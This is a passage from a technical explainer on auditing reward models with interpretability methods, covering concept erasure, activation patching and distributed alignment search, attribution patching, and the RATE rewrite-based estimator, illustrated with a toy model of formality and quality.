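- The score change is r′ − r for each reply, relative to how much scores normally vary. Any change that is the same for all replies to a prompt doesn't matter.
- The rate of flipped preferences is the share of reply pairs in which the other reply now scores higher.
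- The rate of changed best-of-N choices applies when a chatbot writes N replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The auditor counts how often the pick changes and can have people judge whether the new pick is worse.

The score change is the most sensitive of these, since it also shows effects too small to flip a preference.

An auditor could also measure how often the reward model agrees with people's choices, which is the closest equivalent to BERT's accuracy. But this measure can miss a concept that the model uses and people don't care about. If formality adds points but is unrelated to what people prefer, erasing it may even improve agreement.

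Both controls from amnesic probing also apply here. The auditor can remove the same number of random directions, or add the formality labels back and retrain the reward head.

### Complete erasure changes rewards that never used the concept

In the toy model, formal replies are also better on average, so the direction between the two average hidden states is tilted towards quality. It is about (0.62, 0.78). Projecting it out changes the reward from 2q to

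r′ = 1.22q − 0.98g.

The edit worked as intended, since r′ has no correlation with formality. But r′ subtracts points for formality, which the original reward never used. LEACE turns the hidden state into (q − 0.8g, 0), which gives a reward of 2q − 1.6g. This reward is on a different scale from r′ but ranks replies in the same order.

The effect on preferences is large. If q and e (the part of formality unrelated to quality) are normally distributed, the new reward has a 0.6 correlation with the old one and reverses about 30% of preferences between random pairs of replies. The average quality of a best-of-16 choice falls from 1.77 to 1.06. An auditor who relied on these measurements would wrongly report that formality is important to the reward.

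After complete linear erasure, no linear function of the last hidden state correlates with formality, and the reward is one such function. So if the reward correlated with formality before the erasure, it has to change, whether or not the head used formality. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* discusses SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the covariance between the hidden states and the task label. SPLINCE also guarantees linear guardedness, so the same argument applies to it.

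For LEACE, the size of the change also follows from the correlation. Substituting the LEACE edit into the score shows that the edit subtracts β times the output of the least-squares probe, where β is the slope from regressing the reward on that output. In the toy model this slope is 1.6, the same as in the previous section's ordinary regression of reward on formality. At the last layer, the auditor therefore learns nothing more about use from the change in score than from the correlation.

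The table compares three reward functions on the same hidden states. LEACE changes the rewards from the first two by exactly the same amount for every reply, although one uses only quality and the other only formality.

| Original reward | Does it use formality? | After projecting out (0, 1) | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2q | No | 2q | 2q − 1.6g |
| 1.6g | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| q − 0.8g | Yes | q | q − 0.8g |

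The third reward function penalises formality just enough to cancel out the extra reward that formal replies get for their higher quality, so its rewards don't correlate with formality. LEACE therefore leaves them unchanged, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that formality played no part.

The two controls don't catch the error in the first row. In a hidden state with 4,096 entries, removing one random direction would hardly affect the score, so formality would easily pass the random control. If the auditor then restored the value of g and retrained the head, the head could add 1.6g back and recover the original reward exactly, so formality would pass the selectivity control too.

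The same argument applies to the main BERT experiments, because Elazar and colleagues erased each property just before the layer that scores the possible words, and treated that layer as a linear function. Any model that predicts words well will give "the" a higher score where a determiner belongs. That score correlates with part of speech, so complete linear erasure of part of speech must change it, even if BERT recognises each word separately and never uses a general category of determiners.

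An auditor can avoid the problem in the toy model by comparing only replies of equal quality. Among those replies, the average formal and informal hidden states differ only along (0, 1), and projecting it out gives the right answer for all three reward functions. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested a similar refinement of INLP, in which each classifier sees only examples from one class of the main task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise applies its constraint within groups that share a task label. As with the earlier regression on q and g, the auditor has to know what to control for and needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward.

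### Probes that point in the wrong direction

Projecting out (0, 1) worked in the toy model because the probe found exactly the entry that encodes formality. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this method can fail even when some entries of the hidden state encode only the concept and separate its labels perfectly. The probe may still use other entries, although they cannot improve its accuracy.

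This happens because many linear classifiers, including logistic regression trained for long enough on separable data, end up with the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. If the formal and informal replies nearest the boundary also differ in quality, making the boundary depend partly on quality increases that distance.

A small error in the probe's direction can mislead an auditor. If the direction in the toy model were (0.2, 0.98) instead of (0, 1), projecting it out would change the reward from 2q to about 1.92q − 0.39g. The original reward didn't depend on formality, but the new one falls as formality rises. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that predicts people's professions without using gender and becomes unfair after the first projection.

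They also tested INLP on four datasets, including one on the sentiment of tweets. The more strongly the concept correlated with the main task, the more INLP lowered accuracy on that task, until the classifier was guessing at random. When a classifier didn't initially use the concept, INLP either made it do so or lowered its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing is flawed too, because accuracy may drop even when the classifier didn't use the concept.

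LEACE avoids part of this criticism. It computes its direction from averages over all examples rather than from the few nearest a boundary, and it makes the smallest edit that guarantees its result. But that guarantee requires it to remove whatever part of quality correlates with formality.

### Redundant encodings and refitted probes

Erasure can also miss a concept that the model uses. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the hidden state contains the same variable twice, h = (y, y). Suppose y is +1 for a formal reply and −1 for an informal one, and the probe reads only the first entry. Projecting out that entry leaves (0, y). If the reward head reads only the second entry, the score stays the same, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the reward doesn't depend on formality.

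To avoid this mistake, researchers can fit a new probe to the edited hidden states before interpreting the result. Here the new probe decodes formality perfectly from the second entry, which shows that the erasure failed. Mean projection and LEACE would have removed both copies, because the average formal and informal states differ by the same amount in both entries.

Jiang tested this on small networks that track a changing quantity, such as whether a string of bits has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. After Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe was within two percentage points of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 trained networks. On two of the three tasks, the removal lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would normally suggest that they didn't need that quantity.

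Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 of the 128 directions. In nine of the ten combinations of network type and task, this eliminated between 78% and 98% of the networks' accuracy above chance, while removing as many random directions eliminated at most 4%. The apparent lack of effect had come from incomplete erasure. However, the variable in these tests was also the answer the network had to give, and most of the erasures were in the last layer, so a large drop was close to inevitable. The results show that removing one direction is a poor test of necessity, but they are less informative about variables that a network could do without.

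In one network, INLP had to remove only 23 directions to bring a refitted probe's accuracy down to 51.4%, about chance, and the network still did the task perfectly well. Jiang notes that the variable may survive in a form that a linear probe can't read. On a third task, counting brackets, removing 100 random directions did so much damage on its own that Jiang compared the effects of removing 32 instead. In larger pretrained networks with 768 or more entries, erasure brought the probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

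A refitted probe can't distinguish a second copy of formality from something correlated with formality. It succeeds both in Jiang's example and in the toy model. In Jiang's example, formality remains after the first projection and removing it too corrects a false negative, whereas in the toy model quality remains and removing it creates a false positive.

Later layers can also restore what an auditor removes from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the target word visible, probes on later layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. An unchanged reward after erasure in a single early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

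*LEACE* addresses this with concept scrubbing, which erases the concept from each layer in turn, fitting each edit to hidden states already changed by the earlier edits. For the language model LLaMA-7B, scrubbing part-of-speech information raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Scrubbing with SAL, an older linear method, raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods remove part-of-speech information, so the difference probably comes from how much other information they remove.

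### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure both kinds of failure in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* An edit is complete if it fully removes or changes the encoding of the target concept, and selective if it leaves other concepts alone. This selectivity is different from Hewitt and Liang's measure, described earlier. They measure completeness and selectivity with validation probes, which they train separately from the probes that guide the edit.

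For the removal of a concept with k possible labels, completeness is

1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ,

where δ is the total variation distance between the validation probe's predicted probabilities and equal probabilities for all labels. If the probe still gives a reply an 80% chance of being formal, δ is 0.3 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. Selectivity is one minus the change in the predictions for another concept, divided by the largest change possible. If the edit lowers a reply's predicted chance of being accurate from 90% to 70%, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78. The harmonic mean of the two, here 0.53, is the edit's reliability.

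Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb hidden. The target concept was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and the other concept was whether "keys" is singular or plural. No method was reliable in every layer. The two removal methods, including INLP, were far less reliable than methods that change the encoding from singular to plural. The more reliable methods also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb, which is some evidence that the reliability scores measure something relevant.

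Methods that can edit non-linear encodings may be more complete, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that they can do more collateral damage. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same scores to newer language models and reported perfect completeness for its own method, which changes a concept's value instead of removing it. However, even a perfect score depends on the validation probe, because an encoding that the probe can't read doesn't affect the score.

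Canby and colleagues make two arguments in reply to Kumar and colleagues. First, earlier criticisms concerned whether a retrained model could still recover the concept, while an auditor wants to know what the existing model uses. This is a good reply for reward models, where the auditor keeps the head fixed. In the toy model, a new probe could still decode formality after we projected out (0, 1), but the projection correctly showed what the existing head used. Second, they argue that the criticisms apply mainly to linear removal and not to edits that change the concept's value.

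Their validation probes could also catch the false positive from LEACE. Canby and colleagues train these probes on data in which the two concepts are independent, so that a probe for one can't rely on the other. In the toy model, the formality probe would read only g, and the quality probe would read only q. Projecting out (0, 1) would score perfectly on completeness and selectivity. LEACE would also be complete, but it replaces q with q − 0.8g, so its selectivity for quality would be lower. The auditor would then know not to attribute the change in reward to formality alone. But if the auditor had not measured quality, these scores would not reveal the problem.

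## What does swapping or adding activations show?

Erasure removes formality from a hidden state. An auditor can instead change the concept's value, either by replacing some of a reply's activations with those from another reply (activation patching) or by adding a vector that represents formality. Canby and colleagues found that, in BERT, edits that change a concept's value were more reliable than edits that delete it. But swapping or adding activations can also make a reward model appear to use formality when it doesn't, or hide the fact that it does.

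### Patching a pair of replies

Suppose a reward model gives a formal reply 3 points and an informal reply to the same prompt 2 points. To find out which parts of the network produce the difference, an auditor can take these steps:

1. Run the model on both replies and save the activations.
2. Choose a component, such as the output of one layer at the last token.
3. Run the model on the informal reply again, but replace that component's activation with the one saved from the formal reply. Later layers compute as usual.
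4. Record the new score, then repeat with other components and other pairs.

If the new score is 2.6, the patch has moved the score 60% of the way from the informal reply's score to the formal reply's. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the same procedure for language models that predict the next word, with paired inputs such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Nadaf points out that the method suits reward models well because preference data already comes in pairs.

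The score is also a good quantity to measure because, at the last layer, it is continuous and roughly linear in the activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend measures with these properties in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

The auditor learns nothing new from replacing the whole last hidden state, because that state is the reward head's only input. The informal reply then gets the formal reply's score of 3. Patches are informative when they are made in earlier layers or replace only part of a hidden state.

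A patch can also raise a low score just by damaging the model. A reward model with corrupted activations might give every reply a middling score, which would raise the score of a bad reply. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of a similar false positive in language models. To check for this, the auditor can patch in the same component's activations from an unrelated reply.

### Necessity, sufficiency and zero

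Putting an informal activation into the formal run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the higher score, while doing the reverse tests whether the formal activation is sufficient to raise the score. The two tests can give different results. Suppose one component detects a formal greeting and another detects a formal sign-off, and the formal reply has both while the informal reply has neither. The table shows how the score changes when the auditor patches only the greeting component.

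| How the score depends on the components | Informal activation into the formal run | Formal activation into the informal run |
|---|---|---|
| One point if greeting and sign-off are both formal | Falls by 1 | No change |
| One point if at least one is formal | No change | Rises by 1 |
| Half a point for each | Falls by 0.5 | Rises by 0.5 |

*PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere. The first row is a counterexample, because patching the formal activation into the informal run has no effect even though the score depends on that component. An auditor who patches in both directions will find the component in every row.

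A sufficient component may not be the only important one. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that an activation saved from a late layer already reflects everything the earlier layers computed in that run. Patching it in can restore the full score even if the model needed those earlier layers to produce the activation.

Some auditors set an activation to zero instead of swapping in one from another reply, but zero has no special meaning in the network. If an activation equals 5 for every reply and adds 5 points to every score, setting it to zero lowers all scores by 5 points, although it never affects which reply wins. Swapping it between replies or replacing it with its average correctly shows no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer swaps in most situations because swaps change only what differs between the two inputs and tend to keep activations closer to their normal range.

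### Why the pair should differ in only one concept

A swap transfers every difference between the two replies that the component encodes. In one of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation locates where the model represents the language, while patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates where it represents the landmark. In ordinary preference data, the preferred reply may be longer, more accurate and better organised as well as more formal, so a patch that raises the score doesn't show which difference was responsible.

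When the replies differ in length, the auditor also has to decide which tokens correspond. Suppose the formal reply has 120 tokens and the informal one has 80. The 50th token might be in the middle of an explanation in one reply and at the start of a list in the other, and 40 tokens of the formal reply have no counterpart. Copying activations position by position then creates a mixture that matches neither reply, and the score may change because of the mismatch. Patching only the last token avoids this, but it misses information that is still at earlier tokens and reaches the last token only in later layers.

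The cleanest solution is to use minimal pairs with the same number of tokens, such as pairs that swap one greeting for another. Even expanding "don't" to "do not" can shift every later token by one position. But a patching result applies only to the kind of inputs the auditor used, so pairs that differ only in their greetings reveal little about contractions. Several sets of minimal pairs, each varying a different sign of formality, cover more of the ways formality appears.

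### An image model in which decodability and influence came apart

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared patching with probing in a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into square patches and represents each as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the whole image for the final answer. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, which it did with 100% accuracy. Every image used the same grid, so tokens in different images corresponded exactly.

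Huang and Chang saved activations from an image with two objects, A and B, and from a copy without B. In the middle layers, they replaced A's token in the one-object image with A's token from the two-object image. This changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though object A was the same in both images. The reverse swap changed the answer from 2 to 1. A's token therefore carried information about the rest of the image, and later layers used it.

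They also trained linear probes to read the total count from a single token. For object tokens, probe accuracy rose above 90% only in the final layers, where swapping those tokens no longer affected the answer. For the CLS token, probe accuracy was above 90% by the middle layers, but swapping it changed the answer only in the final layers.

If the output layer reads only the CLS token, as is standard in this architecture, nothing in an object's token after the last layer can reach the answer, which would explain the lack of influence at the end. Similarly, a reward model's head reads the last token, so after the last layer a concept that a probe decodes from any other token cannot affect the score.

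The middle-layer result is more surprising, but it doesn't show that the count was absent from the object tokens. Each probe learned from only 750 tokens with 768 entries each, because three quarters of the 1,000 images were used for training. A linear probe could also miss a count in a non-linear form or one spread over several tokens. The swaps suggest that the object tokens held some information about the count, but not all of it. When one image had three objects and the other had only the rectangle, swapping the rectangle's token changed the answer from 1 to 2 in the eighth and ninth layers but never to 3.

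Huang and Chang report the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images. The pairs show that a concept can be easy to decode but have little influence on the model's output, or hard to decode but have a large influence. Because all of the pairs come from one model and one artificial task, they don't show how often this happens in reward models.

### Swapping only part of a hidden state

To test formality alone, an auditor can limit the swap to a direction p that stands for it. If p has length one, and A and B are the formal and informal replies, the patched hidden state is

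h_B′ = h_B + (p·h_A − p·h_B)p.

This swap gives B's hidden state the same component along p as A's and leaves everything at right angles to p unchanged. Such swaps, also called interchange interventions, can replace components along several directions at once.

The auditor still has to find p. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions by gradient descent while the network stays frozen. DAS rotates the hidden state into new coordinates, swaps some of them between two inputs and rotates the result back. It adjusts the rotation until the network's output matches what it should be if only the chosen variable had changed. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many coordinates to swap.

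DAS requires a known correct output for each swap. This is easy to determine for a counting task, but an auditor of a reward model is still trying to find out how formality affects the score. Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the directions encode the intended concept. In the original DAS experiments, a set of directions perfectly matched whether one word's meaning entails another's, but further analysis showed that those directions could be decomposed into representations of the individual words. An apparent direction for formality might likewise encode particular greetings.

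### A false positive in the toy model

In the toy model from earlier, the hidden state is h = (q, g), where q is quality and g is formality, and the reward is 2q. Two replies with hidden states (0, 1) and (0, 0) have equal quality but differ by one unit of formality. Swapping the whole hidden state changes the reward by 0, which is correct.

Now suppose the auditor swaps only along the direction between the average informal and the average formal hidden state. As the previous section showed, this direction is p = (0.62, 0.78), which is tilted towards quality. The formal reply extends 0.78 further along p, so the informal reply's hidden state becomes

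(0, 0) + 0.78 × (0.62, 0.78) ≈ (0.49, 0.61).

The reward rises from 0 to about 0.98. The auditor would conclude that formality adds nearly a point, even though both replies have the same quality and formality has a weight of zero in the head.

The false positive occurs only when p has both a formality part and a quality part, as the table shows. The difference in formality between the replies determines how far the patch moves the hidden state. Because p is tilted towards quality, this movement also changes quality, which affects the reward.

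| Direction of the swap | Change in the hidden state | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Formality only, (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Quality only, (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Difference of averages, (0.62, 0.78) | (0.49, 0.61) | 0.98 |
| Equal mixture, (0.71, 0.71) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 |

Swapping along the equal mixture raises the reward more than swapping along any other direction, so an auditor who trained DAS to maximize this effect would find the most misleading direction. As with erasure, the auditor can avoid this error by estimating p only from replies of equal quality, such as minimal pairs.

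### The interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this kind of false positive an interpretability illusion. It arises when a direction mixes a disconnected part with a dormant part. The disconnected part differs between the two inputs but can't affect the output, while the dormant part could affect the output but doesn't differ between the inputs. In the pair above, formality is disconnected and quality is dormant. Makelov and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, mixing the two parts equally has the greatest effect.

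They found an example in the language model GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John visiting a shop and then has John giving milk to someone, the model fills in "Mary" as the recipient. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first, both in an MLP (a part of the network that processes each token separately) and in the hidden state after the same layer. The MLP has 3,072 internal activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions inside it have no effect on its output.

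The table's middle column shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed, measured by the difference between the two names' scores. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

| What the patch replaces | Preference removed (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in the MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
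| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole hidden state after the layer | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the hidden state | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

In the MLP, swapping one direction had a large effect, but swapping the whole activation had almost none. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when its disconnected part was removed. In the hidden state, all three swaps had similar effects. No direction there was disconnected from everything that followed, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that three important attention heads, which move information between tokens, could not read. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction there with an even stronger effect, so DAS can find a direction with an effect in a component that has learned nothing.

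Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute the term "illusion" and some of the evidence. They say the effects are real and reflect how information is distributed over a network's activations. They also read the 4.2% in the table as a failure to find any structure, because their own work with DAS routinely gives much higher figures, such as about 85% in one study. The percentage of preference removed can also mislead. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about 50% of the preference but leaves the answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to an answer, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

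Another objection concerns the check for a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues illustrate the illusion with a small network that turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and computes the output as twice the second plus the third. The second is always 0, so the output is x and comes entirely from the third. Yet swapping along an equal mixture of the first two activations, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues apply the check to the third activation, which should pass because it determines the output. But when they remove its disconnected part, the same swap between inputs gives an output of only 1.8, rather than 5.

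That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at a length of 0.45. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length one, and with that correction the output is 5, so the third activation passes the check. Wu and colleagues say the correction would strengthen their objection, but here it removes the drop they report. The check is still unreliable, because the misleading mixture also gives 5 and passes. The network has a single output, so removing the disconnected part from either direction leaves the same direction, (0, 2, 1).

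The reward head also has a single output, so at the last layer of a reward model the check always becomes a swap along w. That swap changes the score by exactly as much as swapping the whole hidden state. In the toy model this change is 0, which reveals the false positive. But if the two replies had different scores, the check couldn't show which direction was responsible.

Wu and colleagues' point about distributed information is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know everything a network's activations can do. An auditor wants to know whether the reward responds to formality in ordinary replies, and in the toy model it doesn't. Both sides agree that a direction needs testing on examples that DAS did not train on, although this alone wouldn't catch the illusion. The MLP direction still had its effect when Makelov and colleagues tested it on new names and sentence templates.

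### Adding a direction at several strengths

An auditor can also add the concept direction to the hidden state without using a second reply:

h′ = h + αp.

Plotting the score for several values of α, including negative ones, gives a dose-response curve. Nadaf's library for reward models does this with directions for concepts such as formality and hedging. If the reward model uses formality, the score should change steadily as α increases and move in the opposite direction when α is negative. Random directions of the same length serve as a control.

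At the last layer, the curve is always a straight line with slope w·p, so the auditor could calculate it from the weights. The curve also repeats the error in the toy model, because testing more strengths doesn't correct a wrong direction. Adding the direction between the averages raises the reward by 1.25 points per unit, while adding (0, 1) changes nothing.

In earlier layers the curve can bend, so it is more informative than a single edit. The Pythia experiments described earlier showed that a small edit may have an effect too weak to detect, and that a large edit may have an effect that never occurs in normal use. A curve shows the strength at which the effect begins. If the score changes only when α is many times larger than the usual variation in p·h between replies, the edit is poor evidence about how the model scores real replies.

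### Activations outside their normal range

Swaps can also produce hidden states that no real input would produce, even when every number comes from a real input. Suppose the hidden states of all real replies lie within a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible, but taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping individual entries eventually produces such impossible states for almost any shape. They also tested three common methods, including DAS and adding the difference between two averages, and measured that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

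An edit that moves activations outside their normal range is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a part of the network that real inputs never use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which a positive score means class A. Two kinds of input in class A score 0.25 and 0.5, and two kinds in class B score 0. Adding the difference between the class averages to the class B activations makes both scores positive, but for one of the two, the whole score of 0.5 comes from a unit that is inactive for every natural input. A positive score after the edit therefore doesn't show that the network normally recognises class A in the same way.

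An edit can also seem safe on the inputs an auditor tests but change the output on others. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edits push activations from their natural range and testing the edits in different contexts. They also trained DAS to keep each edited state close to natural states with the intended values. In an artificial task, this reduced their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. They caution that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

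Nadaf's library includes a similar check. It measures how far each patched activation is from those on ordinary preference data, using Mahalanobis distance to account for correlations, and flags distant ones. The check is useful, but it would miss the false positive in the toy model. The patched state (0.49, 0.61) is 0.6 units from the average, while the real formal reply at (0, 1) is 1.7 units away. The patched state is closer because it combines higher formality with higher quality, as most replies do.

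### Other components can make up for a patch

Patching can understate a component's importance because other components compensate for the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another often took over part of its role. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and so might encourage backups.

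Other components usually compensate only partly for the patched one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from that work. If a component of a reward model contributed one point and others replaced 0.7 of it, patching would change the reward by only 0.3 points. An auditor might then dismiss a component that normally produces most of the effect being studied.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured compensation for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. It found compensation for many heads in later layers, including some in the last layer, where no later attention or MLP layer could have caused it. One possible cause is the final normalisation step, which rescales the whole hidden state and is also part of many reward models.

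Auditors can use path patching to separate a component's own contribution from the response of other components. In path patching, the new activation affects only one chosen later component. If that component is the reward head, the patch measures the direct effect on the score. An ordinary patch measures the total effect, including any compensation by other components. The direct effect is more useful for understanding the mechanism, while the total effect shows what the score would be after the edit.

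### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching every component separately can be expensive. For one pair of replies and a reward model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer at each token, patching each activation at a single token would take about 131,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the score is to each activation. If a patch changes an activation a by δ, the estimated change in the score M is

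∇M(a)·δ.

Attribution patching is exact when the score is a linear function of the activation, as it is for the last hidden state. In earlier layers it can be badly wrong. Suppose a reward model encodes the length L of a reply and subtracts (L − 200)²/10,000 points, so replies of 200 words score highest. Raising the encoded length from 100 to 300 words doesn't change the score, because both are 100 words from 200. But at 100 words the score rises by 0.02 points per word, so attribution patching predicts a gain of 4 points for the 200-word change.

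Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that most of the error in attribution patching comes from non-linear steps later in the network, not from the component being patched. The curvature of these later steps was 2 to 66 times larger than the component's own curvature and almost unrelated to it. Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature gave errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

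Their solution is to add the next term of the Taylor expansion,

½ δ·Hδ,

where H contains the second derivatives of the score and so reflects the whole later network. In the length example this term is −4, which cancels the error exactly. The size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate also serves as a warning. Here the ratio is 1, and Zhang and Wang treat values near 1 as a sign that the error may be as large as the estimate.

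Large patches may need several smaller steps. With five steps, the correction reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model of the same size as many reward models. Zhang and Wang suggest first estimating all effects from gradients, then correcting only those with a high ratio. An auditor should still run the actual patches for the few components that a conclusion depends on.

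## What does changing the text being scored show?

An auditor can also test a reward model without access to its activations. For example, the auditor can rewrite a reply to be more formal, keep everything else the same, and compare the two scores. This doesn't require finding a direction for formality, so a tilted direction can't cause a false positive. The hard part is changing only one attribute of a text.

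### The effect that RATE estimates

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measure how much a reward model responds to an attribute by its average treatment effect,

ATE = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))].

Here R(x, y) is the score for reply y to prompt x, y(1) and y(0) are versions of the same reply with and without the attribute, and E is the average over prompts and replies. A dataset normally contains only one of the two versions.

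The auditor can also average over only the replies that already have the attribute, or only those that lack it, and the two averages may differ. For example, making informal replies formal might raise the score by one point on average, while making formal replies informal might lower it by two.

The naive alternative is to subtract the average score of the informal replies from that of the formal ones. In the toy model, the reward is 2q. If replies with g above zero count as formal, the difference is about 2.6 points, all of it due to quality.

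### Why one rewrite is not enough

To create the missing versions, Reber and colleagues told the language model GPT-4o to change one attribute and nothing else. But GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos as well, whichever attribute it was supposed to change.

They demonstrated the problem with film reviews by testing whether starting with a vowel affected the score, which it should not. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see some" and corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. In this comparison, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by two points, but the typos probably caused the difference.

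When a reply was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it. A neutral question about folding clothes had no clear sentiment to reverse, and after two rewrites the clothes in it were "annoyingly the same size".

### How the second rewrite corrects the estimate

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) has GPT-4o rewrite the text again to restore the original attribute, then compares the two rewrites. The second rewrite of the film review began "It was great to see some" and also scored −5.6. Both rewrites had correct spelling, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero.

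To see why this works in general, suppose that the score is A(W) + B(e), where W is 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if not, and e stands for everything the rewriting changes by accident. The difference between the two rewrites is

A(1) − A(0) + B(e₁) − B(e₀),

where e₁ and e₀ are the accidental features of the versions with and without the attribute. If B(e₁) and B(e₀) have the same average, they cancel over many replies and leave the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased under two assumptions: the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else.

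### RATE against naive averages

In the vowel experiment, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

They also estimated the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should respond to whether a review is positive, not how long it is. Using about 9,000 reviews, they raised the share of long reviews from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and lowered it from 50% to 0% among negative ones. The naive estimate changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and the RATE estimate hardly changed.

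On several leading reward models, naive averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent preference for long replies may come from the naive method. They also compared the reward model FsfairX with one that NCSOFT had designed to correct several of FsfairX's biases, including length. By RATE's estimate, NCSOFT's improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared.

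The RATE paper lists eight randomly chosen answers from the length experiment with their scores from the reward model ArmoRM, which range from about 0.08 to 0.17. On these answers, the estimated average effect of being longer is 0.014 from naive averages, 0.019 from single rewrites and 0.002 from RATE. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how large the correction can be. The longer version scores higher in all eight single-rewrite comparisons and in five of the eight RATE comparisons.

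### When the errors do not cancel

RATE's assumption that rewriting causes the same unintended changes in both directions is doubtful for some attributes. If GPT-4o adds typos when it makes a reply informal and removes them when it makes one formal, the estimated effect of formality includes the effect of the typos.

The first rewrite can also delete information that the second one needs. One text in the helpfulness experiment summarised treatments for anxiety and scored 0.164. GPT-4o's unhelpful version was "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When asked to make this version helpful again, GPT-4o requested more details from the user, and the score fell to 0.040. RATE therefore estimates that helpfulness slightly lowers the score for this text. If such cases are common, they explain part of the gap between RATE and the naive averages for helpfulness.

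The other assumption fails if a reward model penalises typos only in formal replies. RATE would then measure the effect of formality in cleaned-up text, which could differ from its effect in the original replies. Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instructions. An auditor can also repeat their experiments by adding a correlation to the data and checking that the estimate stays the same.

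### Changing only the final answer

For some attributes, the auditor can make a small edit instead of having a language model rewrite the text. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, changed only the final answer in solutions to maths problems. For each of seven datasets, they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 100 sampled preference pairs and did the reverse in 100 others. A reward model that responds to the answer should give a lower score after the first edit and a higher score after the second.

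The researchers ran this test to support their own method, CausalRM, which splits the last hidden state into 128 numbers that the reward head reads and 512 that it doesn't. They compared CausalRM with a standard reward model and two earlier methods, GoalRM and InfoRM.

| Effect of the edit | InfoRM | Standard | GoalRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change, correct to wrong | −0.25 | −0.48 | −0.62 | −0.76 |
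| Scores that fell, correct to wrong (%) | 29.1 | 65.0 | 70.1 | 86.1 |
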